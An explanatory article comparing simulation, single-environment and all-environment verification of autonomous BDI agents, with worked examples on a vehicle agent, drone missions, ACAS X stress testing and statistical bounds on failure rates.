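# Simulation, single-environment verification and all-environment verification of autonomous agents

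## What are the three ways of checking an agent?

An autonomous agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information, decides what to do and acts, without a person choosing each step. Researchers have written such programs for search-and-rescue robots, satellites, drones and cruise control. Anyone who has to approve an agent for use will want to know beforehand how it will behave, and there are three main ways to find out. Simulation means running the agent in a modelled environment and observing what it does. In single-environment verification, a computer works through everything the agent could do in one fixed environment. All-environment verification extends that search to every environment the designers can describe.

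*Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, a 2022 paper by Archibald, Calder and two colleagues at the University of Glasgow, shows simulation, single-environment verification and all-environment verification side by side in one diagram. The paper is about agents whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans, but we need only a few definitions to explain how the three methods differ, starting with what an agent does from one moment to the next.

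### The agent and its environment

Xu's slides on the same work, *Verifying Autonomous Agents in Dynamic Environment*, present an agent as a loop. The program perceives (reads in whatever information has arrived), deliberates (decides what to do), acts, and then starts again. The environment is everything outside the agent that determines what information comes in and what the actions achieve. For a drone on patrol, that includes the weather, the people on the ground, and the operator who sends a new task halfway through the flight. It also includes every other drone, since other agents are part of an agent's environment.

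A percept is one item of incoming information, usually a statement that is either true or false, such as "obstacle ahead". Sensors don't produce these statements themselves. A rangefinder produces distances, and separate software turns them into "obstacle" or "no obstacle" before the decision-making program gets them. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, explain that this division matters for checking because the high-level part of such a system hardly ever depends on an exact sensor reading, only on whether a reading has crossed some threshold. For example, a computer can try both possible values of "within its lane", but it can't try the infinitely many possible positions of a vehicle.

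### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Many programs fit this description, including a neural network that steers a car. The Glasgow group's agents are of a narrower type called BDI agents, short for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the statements about itself, other agents and its environment that the program currently stores as true, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the program's goals. Intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing, together with the plans it has committed to for reaching them. These terms come from philosophy, but here they have only a technical meaning. Saying that an agent "believes" there is an obstacle means that the statement "obstacle" follows from the contents of a data store.

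What a BDI agent does depends on its plans, which a programmer writes in advance. A plan has an event that triggers it, a context (a condition that the agent's beliefs have to satisfy before the plan applies) and a body, which is the list of things to do. Fisher and colleagues have a homely example, which in plain notation looks like this:

```
event:    goal "eat"
context:  believes it has money, believes it has no food
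body:     get to the shop, buy food, get home, eat,
          add the belief "eaten"
```

If there is already food in the house, the context is false and the plan does not apply. If the context is true, the first step in the body is a goal, getting to the shop. This goal becomes a new event, and the agent needs another plan to handle it. Such events are internal because one of the agent's plans produced them. External events, such as a percept, a message or a task from an operator, come from outside the agent.

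*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes one pass through the loop for AgentSpeak, the language from which most BDI languages descend. The agent collects percepts and messages, updates its beliefs, and adds the changes to a queue of events. It takes one event from the queue and selects a plan for it, which starts a new intention or extends an existing one. It then picks one of its intentions and carries out a single action from it. The loop restarts with the rest of the plan still waiting, so the agent can react to a new event, such as a ringing phone, partway through a plan.

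BDI agents appeal to people who check software because every decision has an explicit reason, in a form that another program can inspect. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a benefit of putting a BDI agent in charge of a system's high-level decisions is that a tool can exhaustively check the same code that the agent will run in operation.

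### Runs and properties

A state is a snapshot of the agent and its environment at one moment, including all the beliefs, goals, half-finished plans and percepts. A run is one complete sequence of states from the start. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) allow a run to be infinite, which is necessary for a program that never switches off, but they assume that it passes through only finitely many different states. For example, a patrolling drone can circle forever through the same few states.

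A property is a precise statement about runs that the agent has to satisfy. "The drone behaves sensibly" will not do, because no program could decide whether a given sequence of states fits it. Properties also need a way to express time, and two operators do most of the work:

- □p, read "always p", is true if p holds in every state from now on.
- ♢p, read "eventually p", is true if p holds in some state, now or later.

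The formula □¬collision, where ¬ means "not", rules out a collision at any point in the run. The formula □(call → ♢answer) combines the two operators and means that whenever a call comes in, an answer follows at some point. ♢ sets no deadline, so an agent that answers years later still satisfies the formula.

For BDI agents Dennis and colleagues add operators for what is going on inside the program, among them B for a belief, I for an intention and A for the action the agent has just taken. One of their examples concerns a robot that searches collapsed buildings:

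B found_human → ♢(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then eventually it either believes the person is free or intends to free them (∨ means "or").

Strictly, this formula is about the robot's beliefs, not about trapped people, so a robot whose sensors miss someone under the rubble still satisfies it. Dennis and colleagues deliberately replace the requirement □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, which concerns only the agent's beliefs. They do this because nobody has a complete model of a collapsed building, but the agent's program can be read in full. The resulting guarantee covers the agent's decisions, and the accuracy of its beliefs has to be tested separately.

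The order of B and ¬ matters in such formulas. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase □B¬bad as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that paraphrase describes □¬B bad. This second formula is weaker, because an agent with no beliefs on the subject satisfies it but violates □B¬bad.

### The three methods as formulas

Let A be the agent, e an environment, φ a property and Runs(A, e) the set of all runs that A could produce in e. We write r ⊨ φ when φ holds on the run r. The three methods establish the following when they succeed.

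**Simulation:** r ⊨ φ for one r in Runs(A, e).

**Single-environment verification:** r ⊨ φ for every r in Runs(A, e).

**All-environment verification:** r ⊨ φ for every e in E and every r in Runs(A, e).

These symbols restate the diagram by Archibald and colleagues, with the letter E added. The diagram's captions describe simulation as one run in one environment, existing verification as all behaviours in one environment, and their own approach as all behaviours in all possible environments. E stands for a declared class of environments. It is needed because "all possible environments" can only mean those a designer can describe with the percepts and events declared for the agent, not everything that might happen to a machine. For example, if a drone has no percept for volcanic ash, E contains no environment in which the drone detects ash.

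The class E can be quite small. *CAN-Verify* (Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani, 2025) presents a checking tool of the same name and a sample agent that has to get from home to work. The agent may start with a car available, with no car but with the buses running, or with no car and a bus strike. E therefore has three members, which differ only in their starting conditions. The tool builds all possible executions from these starting points, and a user can then check whether the agent eventually believes in every execution that it is at work.

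In a simulation, the simulator supplies the percepts and computes the effects of the actions. Each execution produces one run r, and Baiardi and colleagues note that the simulator can reproduce a run exactly. Both kinds of verification usually use a model checker, a program that automatically explores all the reachable states of a system to decide whether a property holds on every run. If it doesn't, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run on which the property fails.

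If φ holds for every environment in E, it holds for any particular e in E, and if it holds on every run in e, it holds on whichever run a simulation produces. A single run in e that violates φ, however it is found, therefore refutes both the claim that φ holds on every run in e and the claim that it holds for every environment in any class that includes e.

Dennis and colleagues proposed the idea behind all-environment verification in 2013. They suggested having a model checker try all combinations of percepts to check how an agent behaves "no matter what" information it receives. Archibald and colleagues, who present all-environment verification as their own contribution, later built a new framework for agents in a changing environment.

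### Choices of the agent and changes in the environment

Both "every r" and "every e" are needed because of nondeterminism, which means that more than one next step is possible at some point. Some nondeterminism comes from choices inside the agent. *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu, 2025) lists these choices: which event to handle first, which plan to use when several apply, and which intention to advance next. For example, a drone may have a delivery and a patrol under way, and its plans may leave open which one to advance next. The order can matter, because a step of one task may make the other impossible to finish. Choices of this kind put more than one run into Runs(A, e).

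The programming language partly determines whether these choices exist. Xu and colleagues point out that Gwendolen, a BDI language with its own model checker, always takes the first applicable plan, while the formal definitions of BDI languages usually permit any applicable plan. The same plan library can therefore have a single possible run under one interpreter and several under another.

The remaining open points lie in the environment, such as whether the weather turns or a new task arrives. In the formulas, e is one fixed way for the outside world to go. It determines which percepts and events come in at every step, given what the agent has done so far. A day on which the weather turns at noon and a day on which it stays fine are therefore two environments. (Archibald and colleagues instead write the alternatives as open choices in a single model of the environment. For a requirement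 about every run, both approaches cover the same runs.) Changes in the environment add members to E. Single-environment verification holds e fixed, so it covers only the agent's choices.

### One small agent under all three methods

The computer scientist Louise Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later paper with the same title as the 2013 article, uses an agent that a reader can check by hand. It controls a vehicle and has two plans: if it believes there is an obstacle, stop; if it believes there is a path, follow it. The property is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. With "try to stop" taken to mean that the agent issues the stop command, the property becomes

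φ = □(B obstacle → ♢A stop)

The two percepts, "obstacle" and "path", can occur in four combinations: neither, either one alone, or both. For simplicity, we assume each run consists of a single decision, so anything that must happen "eventually" must happen at that decision.

In the original example the plans have an order of priority, so each combination of percepts gives one run, making four in total. If the stop plan comes first, φ holds on all four runs. If the path plan comes first, φ fails when both percepts hold, because the vehicle follows the path towards the obstacle. Dennis calls this typical of the errors her approach detects, in which the programmer has written a reasonable rule for each situation but got the priority wrong for when two situations occur at once. This agent has no choices of its own, so in any one environment a single simulation covers everything that single-environment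 verification would.

Showing the difference between the two requires an agent with an open choice. In this variant, made up for illustration and not taken from Dennis's paper, neither plan has priority, and the agent may pick either when both apply.

| Percepts | Plans that apply | Possible runs | Does φ hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | does nothing | yes |
| path | follow | follows the path | yes |
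| obstacle | stop | stops | yes |
| obstacle and path | stop, follow | stops | yes |
| | | follows the path | no |

In the environment where both percepts hold, the agent can choose either of two plans. A simulation executes the agent once. If the agent happens to pick the stop plan, the run satisfies φ and the engineer records a pass, even though the agent could just as easily have picked the other plan. Single-environment verification explores both choices in the same environment, and the model checker returns the run in which the agent believes there is an obstacle and follows the path anyway. Checking this one environment is enough to find that run, because the choice between plans is the agent's and it arises in this environment.

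Suppose the engineer had picked the environment with an obstacle and no path. Only the stop plan applies there, so Runs(A, e) has a single member and the exhaustive check passes. This result is correct, because the agent cannot violate φ in that environment. The check also passes with a path and no obstacle, because the agent never believes there is an obstacle, so φ requires nothing of it. Longer runs do not necessarily help. On a test track where the vehicle follows a marked path for an hour and meets an obstacle only after the path has ended, the agent makes thousands of decisions, but the two percepts never coincide and φ holds on every run.

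For all-environment verification, let E contain all four combinations. There are five runs to examine, and the last row of the table is the counterexample. Whether verification finds it depends on what the designers put into E. If they had declared that "obstacle" and "path" never arrive together, perhaps because they expected any obstacle to hide the path from the camera, E would have three members and the faulty agent would pass.

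Adding "believes there is no obstacle" to the context of the path plan fixes the problem. Only the stop plan then applies when both percepts hold, so each of the four environments has exactly one run, and φ holds on all four runs.

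## What can simulation runs show, and how many are needed?

An engineer can simulate the two-plan vehicle agent on paper. Simulating a real robot requires software that generates situations, runs the agent in them and judges the results, because thousands of runs are too many for people to watch.

### Building a simulation test

*Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) adapted a method from the microchip industry to robots that work next to people. A test generator writes a scenario, such as a person switching on the robot, waiting two seconds and then looking at the object it is holding. A driver program turns the scenario into the signals that the robot's software would receive, while a physics simulator computes how arms and objects move. The simulated robot runs the actual robot's control code. A checker compares each run with the requirements, and a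 coverage collector records what the tests have exercised so far.

The generator chooses events pseudorandomly, so the same starting number (the seed) always reproduces the same test, and an engineer who finds a failure can replay it. Random choice also produces situations that nobody thought of, though many are useless, such as a person who never switches the robot on. Engineers add constraints to exclude the useless ones.

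Properties need slight changes before a checker can use them, because a simulation ends. No finite run can violate the vehicle agent's property, □(B obstacle → ♢A stop), because the agent might issue the stop command just after the simulation finishes. The checker needs a deadline, such as "the agent issues the stop command within half a second". Araiza-Illan and colleagues gave their robot three seconds to let go of an object once its sensors showed that the person was ready. "Always" also becomes "for as long as the simulation lasted".

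Tests that find no violation of a property are not evidence that it holds if they never reach the situation the property is about. In 100 random tests of the same robot, the checker found no violation of the rule about letting go, but the sensors never showed a person who was ready.

The coverage collector is meant to reveal such gaps. It can count the lines of code the tests have executed or the requirements they have triggered. Neither count is enough for the faulty vehicle agent, which goes wrong only when it perceives both an obstacle and a path. One run with only an obstacle and one with only a path will execute every line of both plans and trigger the requirement, and the agent will pass. Counting combinations of percepts would show that the tests had missed "obstacle and path". *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) does this for pairs of human and robot behaviour.

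### What one run proves

A failing run proves that there is a fault in the simulated system, but the fault may not be in the agent. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that the engineer may have written the requirement badly, or the test software may be wrong. Someone has to replay the run to find the cause.

A passing run proves only that the agent satisfied the property on that run, as in the vehicle agent example. To conclude anything more general from passing runs, engineers need many of them and statistical analysis.

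### From many runs to a failure rate

Suppose each run draws its scenario independently from the same distribution, meaning the same set of possible scenarios with the same probabilities. Any random choices by the agent also keep the same probabilities throughout. Let p be the probability that a run violates the property. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

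(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n is −ln 0.05, about 2.996, rounded up. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound on the failure probability is therefore about 1%. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million such runs, and the calculation no longer applies if even one run fails.

The 95% means that an agent with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. It doesn't mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%. That chance also depends on how reliable we thought the agent was before the runs.

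When some runs fail, the natural estimate of p is the fraction that failed. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an estimate goes wrong by more than a chosen margin ε:

P(|estimate − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't depend on the agent, so the number is the same for a thermostat and a fleet of drones. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs.

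This approach is called statistical model checking. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes it as simulating a system for finitely many runs and testing whether the sample is good enough evidence that the property holds. It appeals to people whose models are too large to explore exhaustively. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that the simulator needs only constant memory, because it can discard each run after recording the result.

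Budde and colleagues also show that 18,445 runs are more than necessary. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact probabilities of getting each number of failures, needs at most 9,701 for the same guarantee. Of the ten tools they surveyed that let a user specify ε for a probability, only two used a provably sound method by default, so the others may give wrong answers more often than their stated error rates.

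The Wald interval, the most familiar textbook formula, is one of the unsound methods, and it breaks down when no failures are observed. Its width is proportional to √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed failure fraction and n is the number of runs. If 300 runs produce no failures, q is zero and so is the width, which wrongly suggests that the agent never fails. Budde and colleagues show that even the Clopper-Pearson interval becomes unsound if runs continue until the interval looks narrow enough, because the decision to stop then depends on the results.

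### The distribution behind the number

Both formulas hold only for the distribution from which the generator drew the scenarios. Suppose the vehicle agent picks at random when both plans apply, and an obstacle and a path coincide in one scenario out of 1,000. The agent then fails in one run out of 2,000 and has an 86% chance of passing 300 runs in a row. After it passes, the engineer correctly reports that the failure rate is below 1%. If the vehicle then moves, with the same code, to a site where obstacles and paths coincide in one scenario out of ten, it fails in 5% of runs.

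The same thing happens with real systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces test figures for ACAS X, software that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The figures give the probability of a near mid-air collision, when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They are shown below with the figures for TCAS, the older system ACAS X is meant to replace.

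| Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 | 20% |
| 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 | 54% |

One version of ACAS X has a failure rate about a hundred times higher in the last row than in the first. The difference comes from the choice of encounters, and no number of extra runs within one row would have revealed it. The two systems rank in the same order in all three rows, so simulation seems more reliable here for comparing them than for estimating the absolute failure rate of either one.

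### The RAND calculation

The no-failure formula became well known through its application to autonomous cars on real roads. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, treated each mile of driving as one run. In 2013, 1.09 people died in American traffic per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

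That calculation was optimistic because it assumed no deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. The same no-failure calculation for reported crashes of any severity gives only 1.6 million miles, because crashes are much more common than deaths.

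Not everyone accepted the conclusion. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculated that a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes would require only millions of miles in the United States and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where human drivers already have so few fatal crashes. A researcher raised a more basic objection on a system-safety mailing list, under the heading *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Engineers developing a car know more about it than its mileage, the researcher argued, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence they already had. This seems statistically right to me, but it doesn't make road testing sufficient, because the same researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on how confident one was at the start.

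### Looking for rare failures

A simulator completes runs far faster than a fleet of cars, as the 75 million aircraft encounters show. Even in that many runs, a failure that occurs once in a billion would probably not appear. Engineers therefore steer the simulator towards failures, and their method determines whether they can still calculate a failure rate.

Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur, then gives each failure in them less weight, so the runs can still be used to estimate the real failure rate. If a scenario x has true probability P(x) and the generator draws it with probability Q(x), a failure in x counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a failure.

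For the vehicle agent, suppose the generator puts the obstacle on the path in half of all scenarios instead of one in 1,000. The agent then fails in a quarter of the runs, and each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0005, which matches the true rate of one in 2,000. To reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true rate, plain sampling needs about 200,000 runs and weighted sampling about 300.

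The method looks better in this invented example than it would in practice, because we already knew which scenarios were dangerous. If the generator produces the wrong scenarios too often, it can make the real failures even harder to find. The weights also depend on P(x), so we need to know how often the dangerous scenarios occur in reality. Researchers have nonetheless applied such methods to self-driving software, for instance in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018).

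Adaptive stress testing gives up on the failure rate and looks for the most likely way to fail. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X. They fixed the starting positions of two aircraft and let a search algorithm choose what the pilots did whenever they were not following an instruction from ACAS X. The algorithm scored each simulated encounter as follows:

- a reward if it ended in a near-collision;
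- otherwise, a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft;
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of what the pilots had just done.

Because almost every encounter ends safely, the algorithm needs the distance penalty to measure whether it is getting closer to a collision. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the last item favours ordinary flying over wild manoeuvres. Without it, the search would soon find collisions in which a pilot swerves at the last moment. A pilot can always cause a collision this way, so these cases are of little use to a designer.

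Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters in this way and found near-collisions in 18 of them. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had issued its instructions but before the pilots responded. One aircraft then began to climb from below the other. In a separate experiment, they gave their algorithm and plain random sampling the same computing time. Random sampling found no near-collisions at any of the time limits they tried, so the experiment shows that their algorithm has a clear advantage, but not how many times faster it is.

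The 18% is the search's success rate, not an estimate of how often aircraft nearly collide. The other 82 encounters are not certified safe, because a near-collision may have been impossible from those starting positions or the algorithm may have missed it.

Accurate simulators are slow, so searching them for failures takes a lot of computing time. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first look for failures in a faster, less accurate simulator and then move to the accurate one. Across several case studies, this took significantly fewer steps in the accurate simulator than searching it directly. The lack of feedback when crashes are rare remains a problem in more recent work. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes a "risk field" to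 signal danger to learning algorithms more often than crashes alone would.

Whatever search method engineers use, they can't reuse its runs to estimate the failure rate of the worst scenario it found. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) illustrates the problem with coin tosses. If someone repeats a coin-tossing experiment a million times, keeps only the series with the most heads and calculates a 95% interval from it, a fair coin will almost certainly look biased. Engineers can avoid this by picking the scenario first and then estimating its failure rate from new runs.

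### What a simulator includes and leaves out

Simulation can handle details such as continuous motion, sensor noise and exact timing, which exhaustive methods usually have to simplify or drop. A simulator only has to calculate what happens next in one run, whereas an exhaustive check has to represent every possible next state. Dixon's *Verifying Autonomous Robots* describes a model of a household robot's decision rules from which the modellers had to remove some of the timing details to keep it finite and reasonably small. Simulation also doesn't require the program's source code. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not inspect.

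Some projects combine exhaustive and statistical model checking. *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, 2020) uses exhaustive model checking for the mission plans of driverless wheel loaders, where the choices are discrete, and statistical model checking for their continuous movement and collision avoidance.

The main weakness of simulation is that the simulator may be wrong about the world. Lee and colleagues acknowledge what theirs omits. Its pilots obey every instruction perfectly after a fixed delay and never receive the early traffic warnings that real pilots get, so some of the near-collisions are even less likely in reality than in the simulator. Its radar has no noise, so no search in that simulator, however long, could have found a failure caused by radar noise. Yet the same paper lists noisy surveillance among the reasons why ACAS X cannot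 eliminate near-collisions altogether.

More runs do not help with this. Let p_sim be the failure rate in the simulator and p_real the rate in the world. Then

|estimate − p_real| ≤ |estimate − p_sim| + |p_sim − p_real|

Extra runs shrink the first term on the right but not the second. The ACAS X table gives some idea of how large the second term might be, since changing the encounters alone changed the failure rate by a factor of a hundred. But every figure in that table comes from a simulator, so the table shows how much results differ between sets of simulated encounters, not how much they differ from real flights. Measuring that difference requires trials with real equipment, and if failures are rare, the same calculation as in the RAND report determines how many trials are needed.

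## What does checking every behaviour in one environment add?

In a fixed environment, a BDI agent's runs differ only in which events, plans and intentions it chooses, and single-environment verification checks every combination of these choices. Suppose the drone has a delivery and a patrol to do, and has three plans for the delivery, each with a different route. It can start with either task, take any of the three routes, and switch tasks after any action. Most of the different runs come from this switching.

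### Counting the orders

If two intentions, A and B, have three steps each, an order of their steps can be written as a row of three As and three Bs, such as AABBAB. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 such orders. For three intentions with three steps each, there are 9!/(3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680.

There are far fewer states than orders in which the steps can run. If the intentions are independent, meaning that no step of one affects what the others can do, the agent's state depends only on how many steps of each intention it has completed. Two intentions of three steps each have 4 × 4 = 16 states, because the agent can have completed 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps of each. In general, n intentions of k steps each have (nk)!/(k!)^n orders but only (k + 1)^n states.

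| Intentions of three steps | Orders | States |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,680 | 64 |
| 10 | about 4 × 10^24 | 1,048,576 |

A model checker uses this difference by storing every state it has visited. Doing A's first step and then B's leads to the same state as the reverse order. The state contains everything that determines what can happen next, including the half-finished plans, so the checker doesn't need to explore it again. The 20 orders of two intentions contain 120 steps, but the checker covers them all by following the 24 different steps that connect the 16 states.

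The number of states still grows exponentially, since each extra intention multiplies it by four. Intentions that affect each other can also produce more states, because the agent's beliefs may then depend on the order of the steps.

Repeating a simulation is a poor substitute for this search. If the agent picks an intention at random before each step, the order AAABBB has a probability of 1/8 and ABABAB only 1/32, so some orders turn up much less often than others. Many agent programs don't pick at random. One that alternates between its intentions will always produce ABABAB, however many times the engineer repeats the simulation.

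### How the search works

The vehicle agent is small enough to check by hand. This example uses the version in which neither plan has priority, in the environment where the agent perceives both an obstacle and a path. The property to check is φ = □(B obstacle → ♢A stop). One standard method for checking it has four steps.

**1. Build the reachable states.** The model checker starts from the initial state, works out every state that one step can lead to, stores the new ones and repeats this until it finds no more. Here it finds three states:

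- s0: the agent believes there is an obstacle and a path, and has not acted yet;
- s1: the agent has issued the stop command;
- s2: the agent is following the path.

The agent does nothing more after s1 or s2. The method works with infinite runs, so the checker treats a finished run as repeating its last state forever.

**2. The checker turns the negated property into an automaton.** The negation of φ is ♢(B obstacle ∧ □¬A stop), which means at some point the agent believes there is an obstacle and from then on never issues the stop command. The automaton is an abstract machine that reads a run one state at a time and accepts exactly the runs that violate φ.

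This automaton has two states of its own, W (waiting) and V (violation). In W it can read anything and stay there. When it reads a state in which the agent believes there is an obstacle and has not just issued the stop command, it may also move to V. In V it can read only states without a stop command. It accepts a run if there is some way of reading it that visits V infinitely often. (The name for this type of machine is a Büchi automaton.)

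**3. Search the combination.** The checker pairs each agent state with each automaton state and lets the two advance together. It looks for a pair containing V that is reachable from the start and can lead back to itself. In the example, the automaton can move to V as soon as it reads s0. If the agent then stops, the automaton cannot read s1 from V, and this branch ends. If the agent follows the path, the pair (s2, V) repeats forever, so the checker has found an accepting run.

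**4. Return the counterexample.** The result is s0 followed by a loop that repeats s2 forever. An engineer can see from this that the agent believed there was an obstacle, followed the path and never stopped.

Looking for loops is enough because there are finitely many pairs, so an infinite run must revisit at least one. Therefore, if any run violates φ, so does one made of a path followed by a loop. If the search finds no such loop, φ holds on every run of the model. Many checkers build the states as they search, so they can report a failure early, but they can report a pass only after searching everything.

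### Translating an agent for an existing model checker

Using this method on a BDI agent requires a description of the agent that a model checker accepts. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues automatically translate AgentSpeak programs into Promela, the input language of the Spin model checker. Beliefs and events become queues in Promela, and each plan's body becomes a procedure with a counter that records the next step. The paper also gives a translation into Java, for a checker that works on Java programs.

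The search ends only if the number of states is finite, so the user has to set limits, for example on how many beliefs, waiting events and active plans the agent can have at once. If the agent needs more active plans than the limit allows, the verification stops with an error instead of leaving out the extra plan and reporting a pass.

The user also writes the environment as a separate process that reads the agents' actions and updates their percepts. The resulting proof covers only that environment.

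By default, the translated agent handles events in order of arrival, tries plans in the order the programmer wrote them, and works on its intentions in turn. These rules settle all three choices, so in a fixed environment a single agent has exactly one run, like the vehicle agent whose plans had an order of priority. Checking only that run is acceptable if the agent will use the same rules in operation, but the result doesn't apply to an interpreter with different rules. The check is more useful when there are several agents, because Spin explores the different orders in which they can act.

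### Encoding the language itself

In *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022) object that nobody has proved that the Promela translation behaves as AgentSpeak should. They also point out that checking an implementation shows how a system will operate, which may differ from how it should operate under its language's definition. They encode that definition instead, so that the model includes every choice the language permits.

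The language they use is CAN, the Conceptual Agent Notation, which contains AgentSpeak and adds three features:

- **Declarative goals.** A goal has a success condition, a failure condition and a program. The agent keeps retrying the program until one of the conditions becomes true.
- **Concurrency within a plan.** A plan can start two activities and leave the order of their steps open.
- **Failure recovery.** When the agent selects a plan, it keeps the others for the same event as backups and can try one of them if the first plan fails.

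The rules that define CAN specify which steps an agent can take. For example, one lets the agent turn any waiting event into an intention, another lets it advance any intention by one step, and a third lets it select any plan whose context is true. If a rule applies in several ways, the agent has a choice.

Archibald and colleagues express these rules as bigraphs, a type of diagram invented by Robin Milner. In a bigraph, objects can contain other objects, and links connect objects regardless of where they are. Each state of the agent is a bigraph with four regions, for its beliefs, desires, intentions and plans. For example, a link connects each event to the set of plans that can handle it. Reaction rules change the agent's state by replacing one pattern in the bigraph with another. When an action deletes a belief, for instance, a reaction rule removes the corresponding object from the beliefs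 region.

A program called BigraphER applies the rules in every possible way until it has found all the reachable states. It then passes them to PRISM, an existing model checker, which checks the property.

The paper proves that for every step CAN allows, some finite sequence of reactions produces it, so the model includes every behaviour CAN allows. The theorem alone doesn't rule out extra behaviours that CAN would not allow. If a requirement must hold in every run, these could cause false alarms but could not hide a fault.

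The encoding also exposed gaps in CAN. Published definitions of the language disagree about when the agent may switch to a backup plan. CAN also removes an intention in the same way whether it has succeeded or failed, so a drone whose mission fails would satisfy the property "eventually the intention is gone". Archibald and colleagues split the removal rule into one for success and one for failure, so that their properties could require success.

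### What the check found in four drone programs

The case study covers a drone that patrols an area, a drone that retrieves an object, and two versions of a drone that collects dust and takes photographs after a volcanic eruption.

| Drone program | Property | Does it hold? | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | the drone keeps coming back to its patrol goal | yes | 239 | 287 |
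| Sensing, one intention | both tasks succeed on every run | no | 731 | 879 |
| Sensing, two intentions | not checked | – | 856 | 1,074 |
| Retrieval | the task succeeds on every run | yes | 644 | 922 |

The failure in the third kind of mission, sensing, comes purely from the order of the steps. The drone has two tasks with three actions each:

```
dust:   collect dust;  analyse;     send back
photo:  focus camera;  save shots;  zip shots
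```

Xu and colleagues, who reuse the example, list what each action needs and changes. Collecting dust takes up the drone's working memory, and saving the shots takes up its storage. Sending the results back needs free storage, and zipping the shots needs free memory. Either of these final actions releases both resources. If the drone collects dust and saves its shots before finishing either task, it can't finish either one, because each task's final action needs the resource that the other task is using.

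Once the drone has selected a plan for each task, there are 20 possible orders for the six actions. Going through them by hand shows that both tasks succeed in only five. The drone has to finish with the dust before it saves any shots, or finish with the photographs before it collects any dust. A simulated drone that completes one task before starting the other always passes, while one that alternates between them always fails. If it chooses between the tasks at random before each action, it passes 7/16 of the time (about 44%). A single simulation could therefore easily miss the fault, which the model checker is guaranteed to find.

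The table has 731 states for this agent, not 16, because the bigraph model also includes plan selection, belief checks and other stages between the agent's steps.

In the version with two intentions, the tasks arrive as separate events. Archibald and colleagues could build all 856 states but couldn't check whether both tasks succeed. CAN has no identifiers for intentions, so the property couldn't refer to a particular one. They suggest adding identifiers to the language.

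The positive result for the retrieval drone does not guarantee that the drone retrieves the object. Its program has three plans for flying to the object by different routes, a plan for returning to base if a sensor fails, and a plan for parking and sending its position if the engine fails. The task counts as a success if any of these plans runs to its end, so a drone that returns to base without the object still satisfies the property.

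### Several starting points

Building such a model by hand takes expertise that most agent programmers don't have. CAN-Verify, the tool with the home-to-work example, automates this. It checks a CAN program for errors such as an undefined action, translates the program into bigraphs, and runs BigraphER and PRISM. By default it reports whether the agent's task succeeds on all runs or some runs, and whether it fails on all runs or some runs. Users can add requirements in English, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds", but these must follow fixed templates in which only the belief names vary.

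Xu and colleagues used the tool to check the sensing drone and found that its mission does not always succeed. They suggest that the programmer confirm the cause by making the drone finish with the dust before it starts on the photographs. With that change, the tool shows that the mission succeeds on every run.

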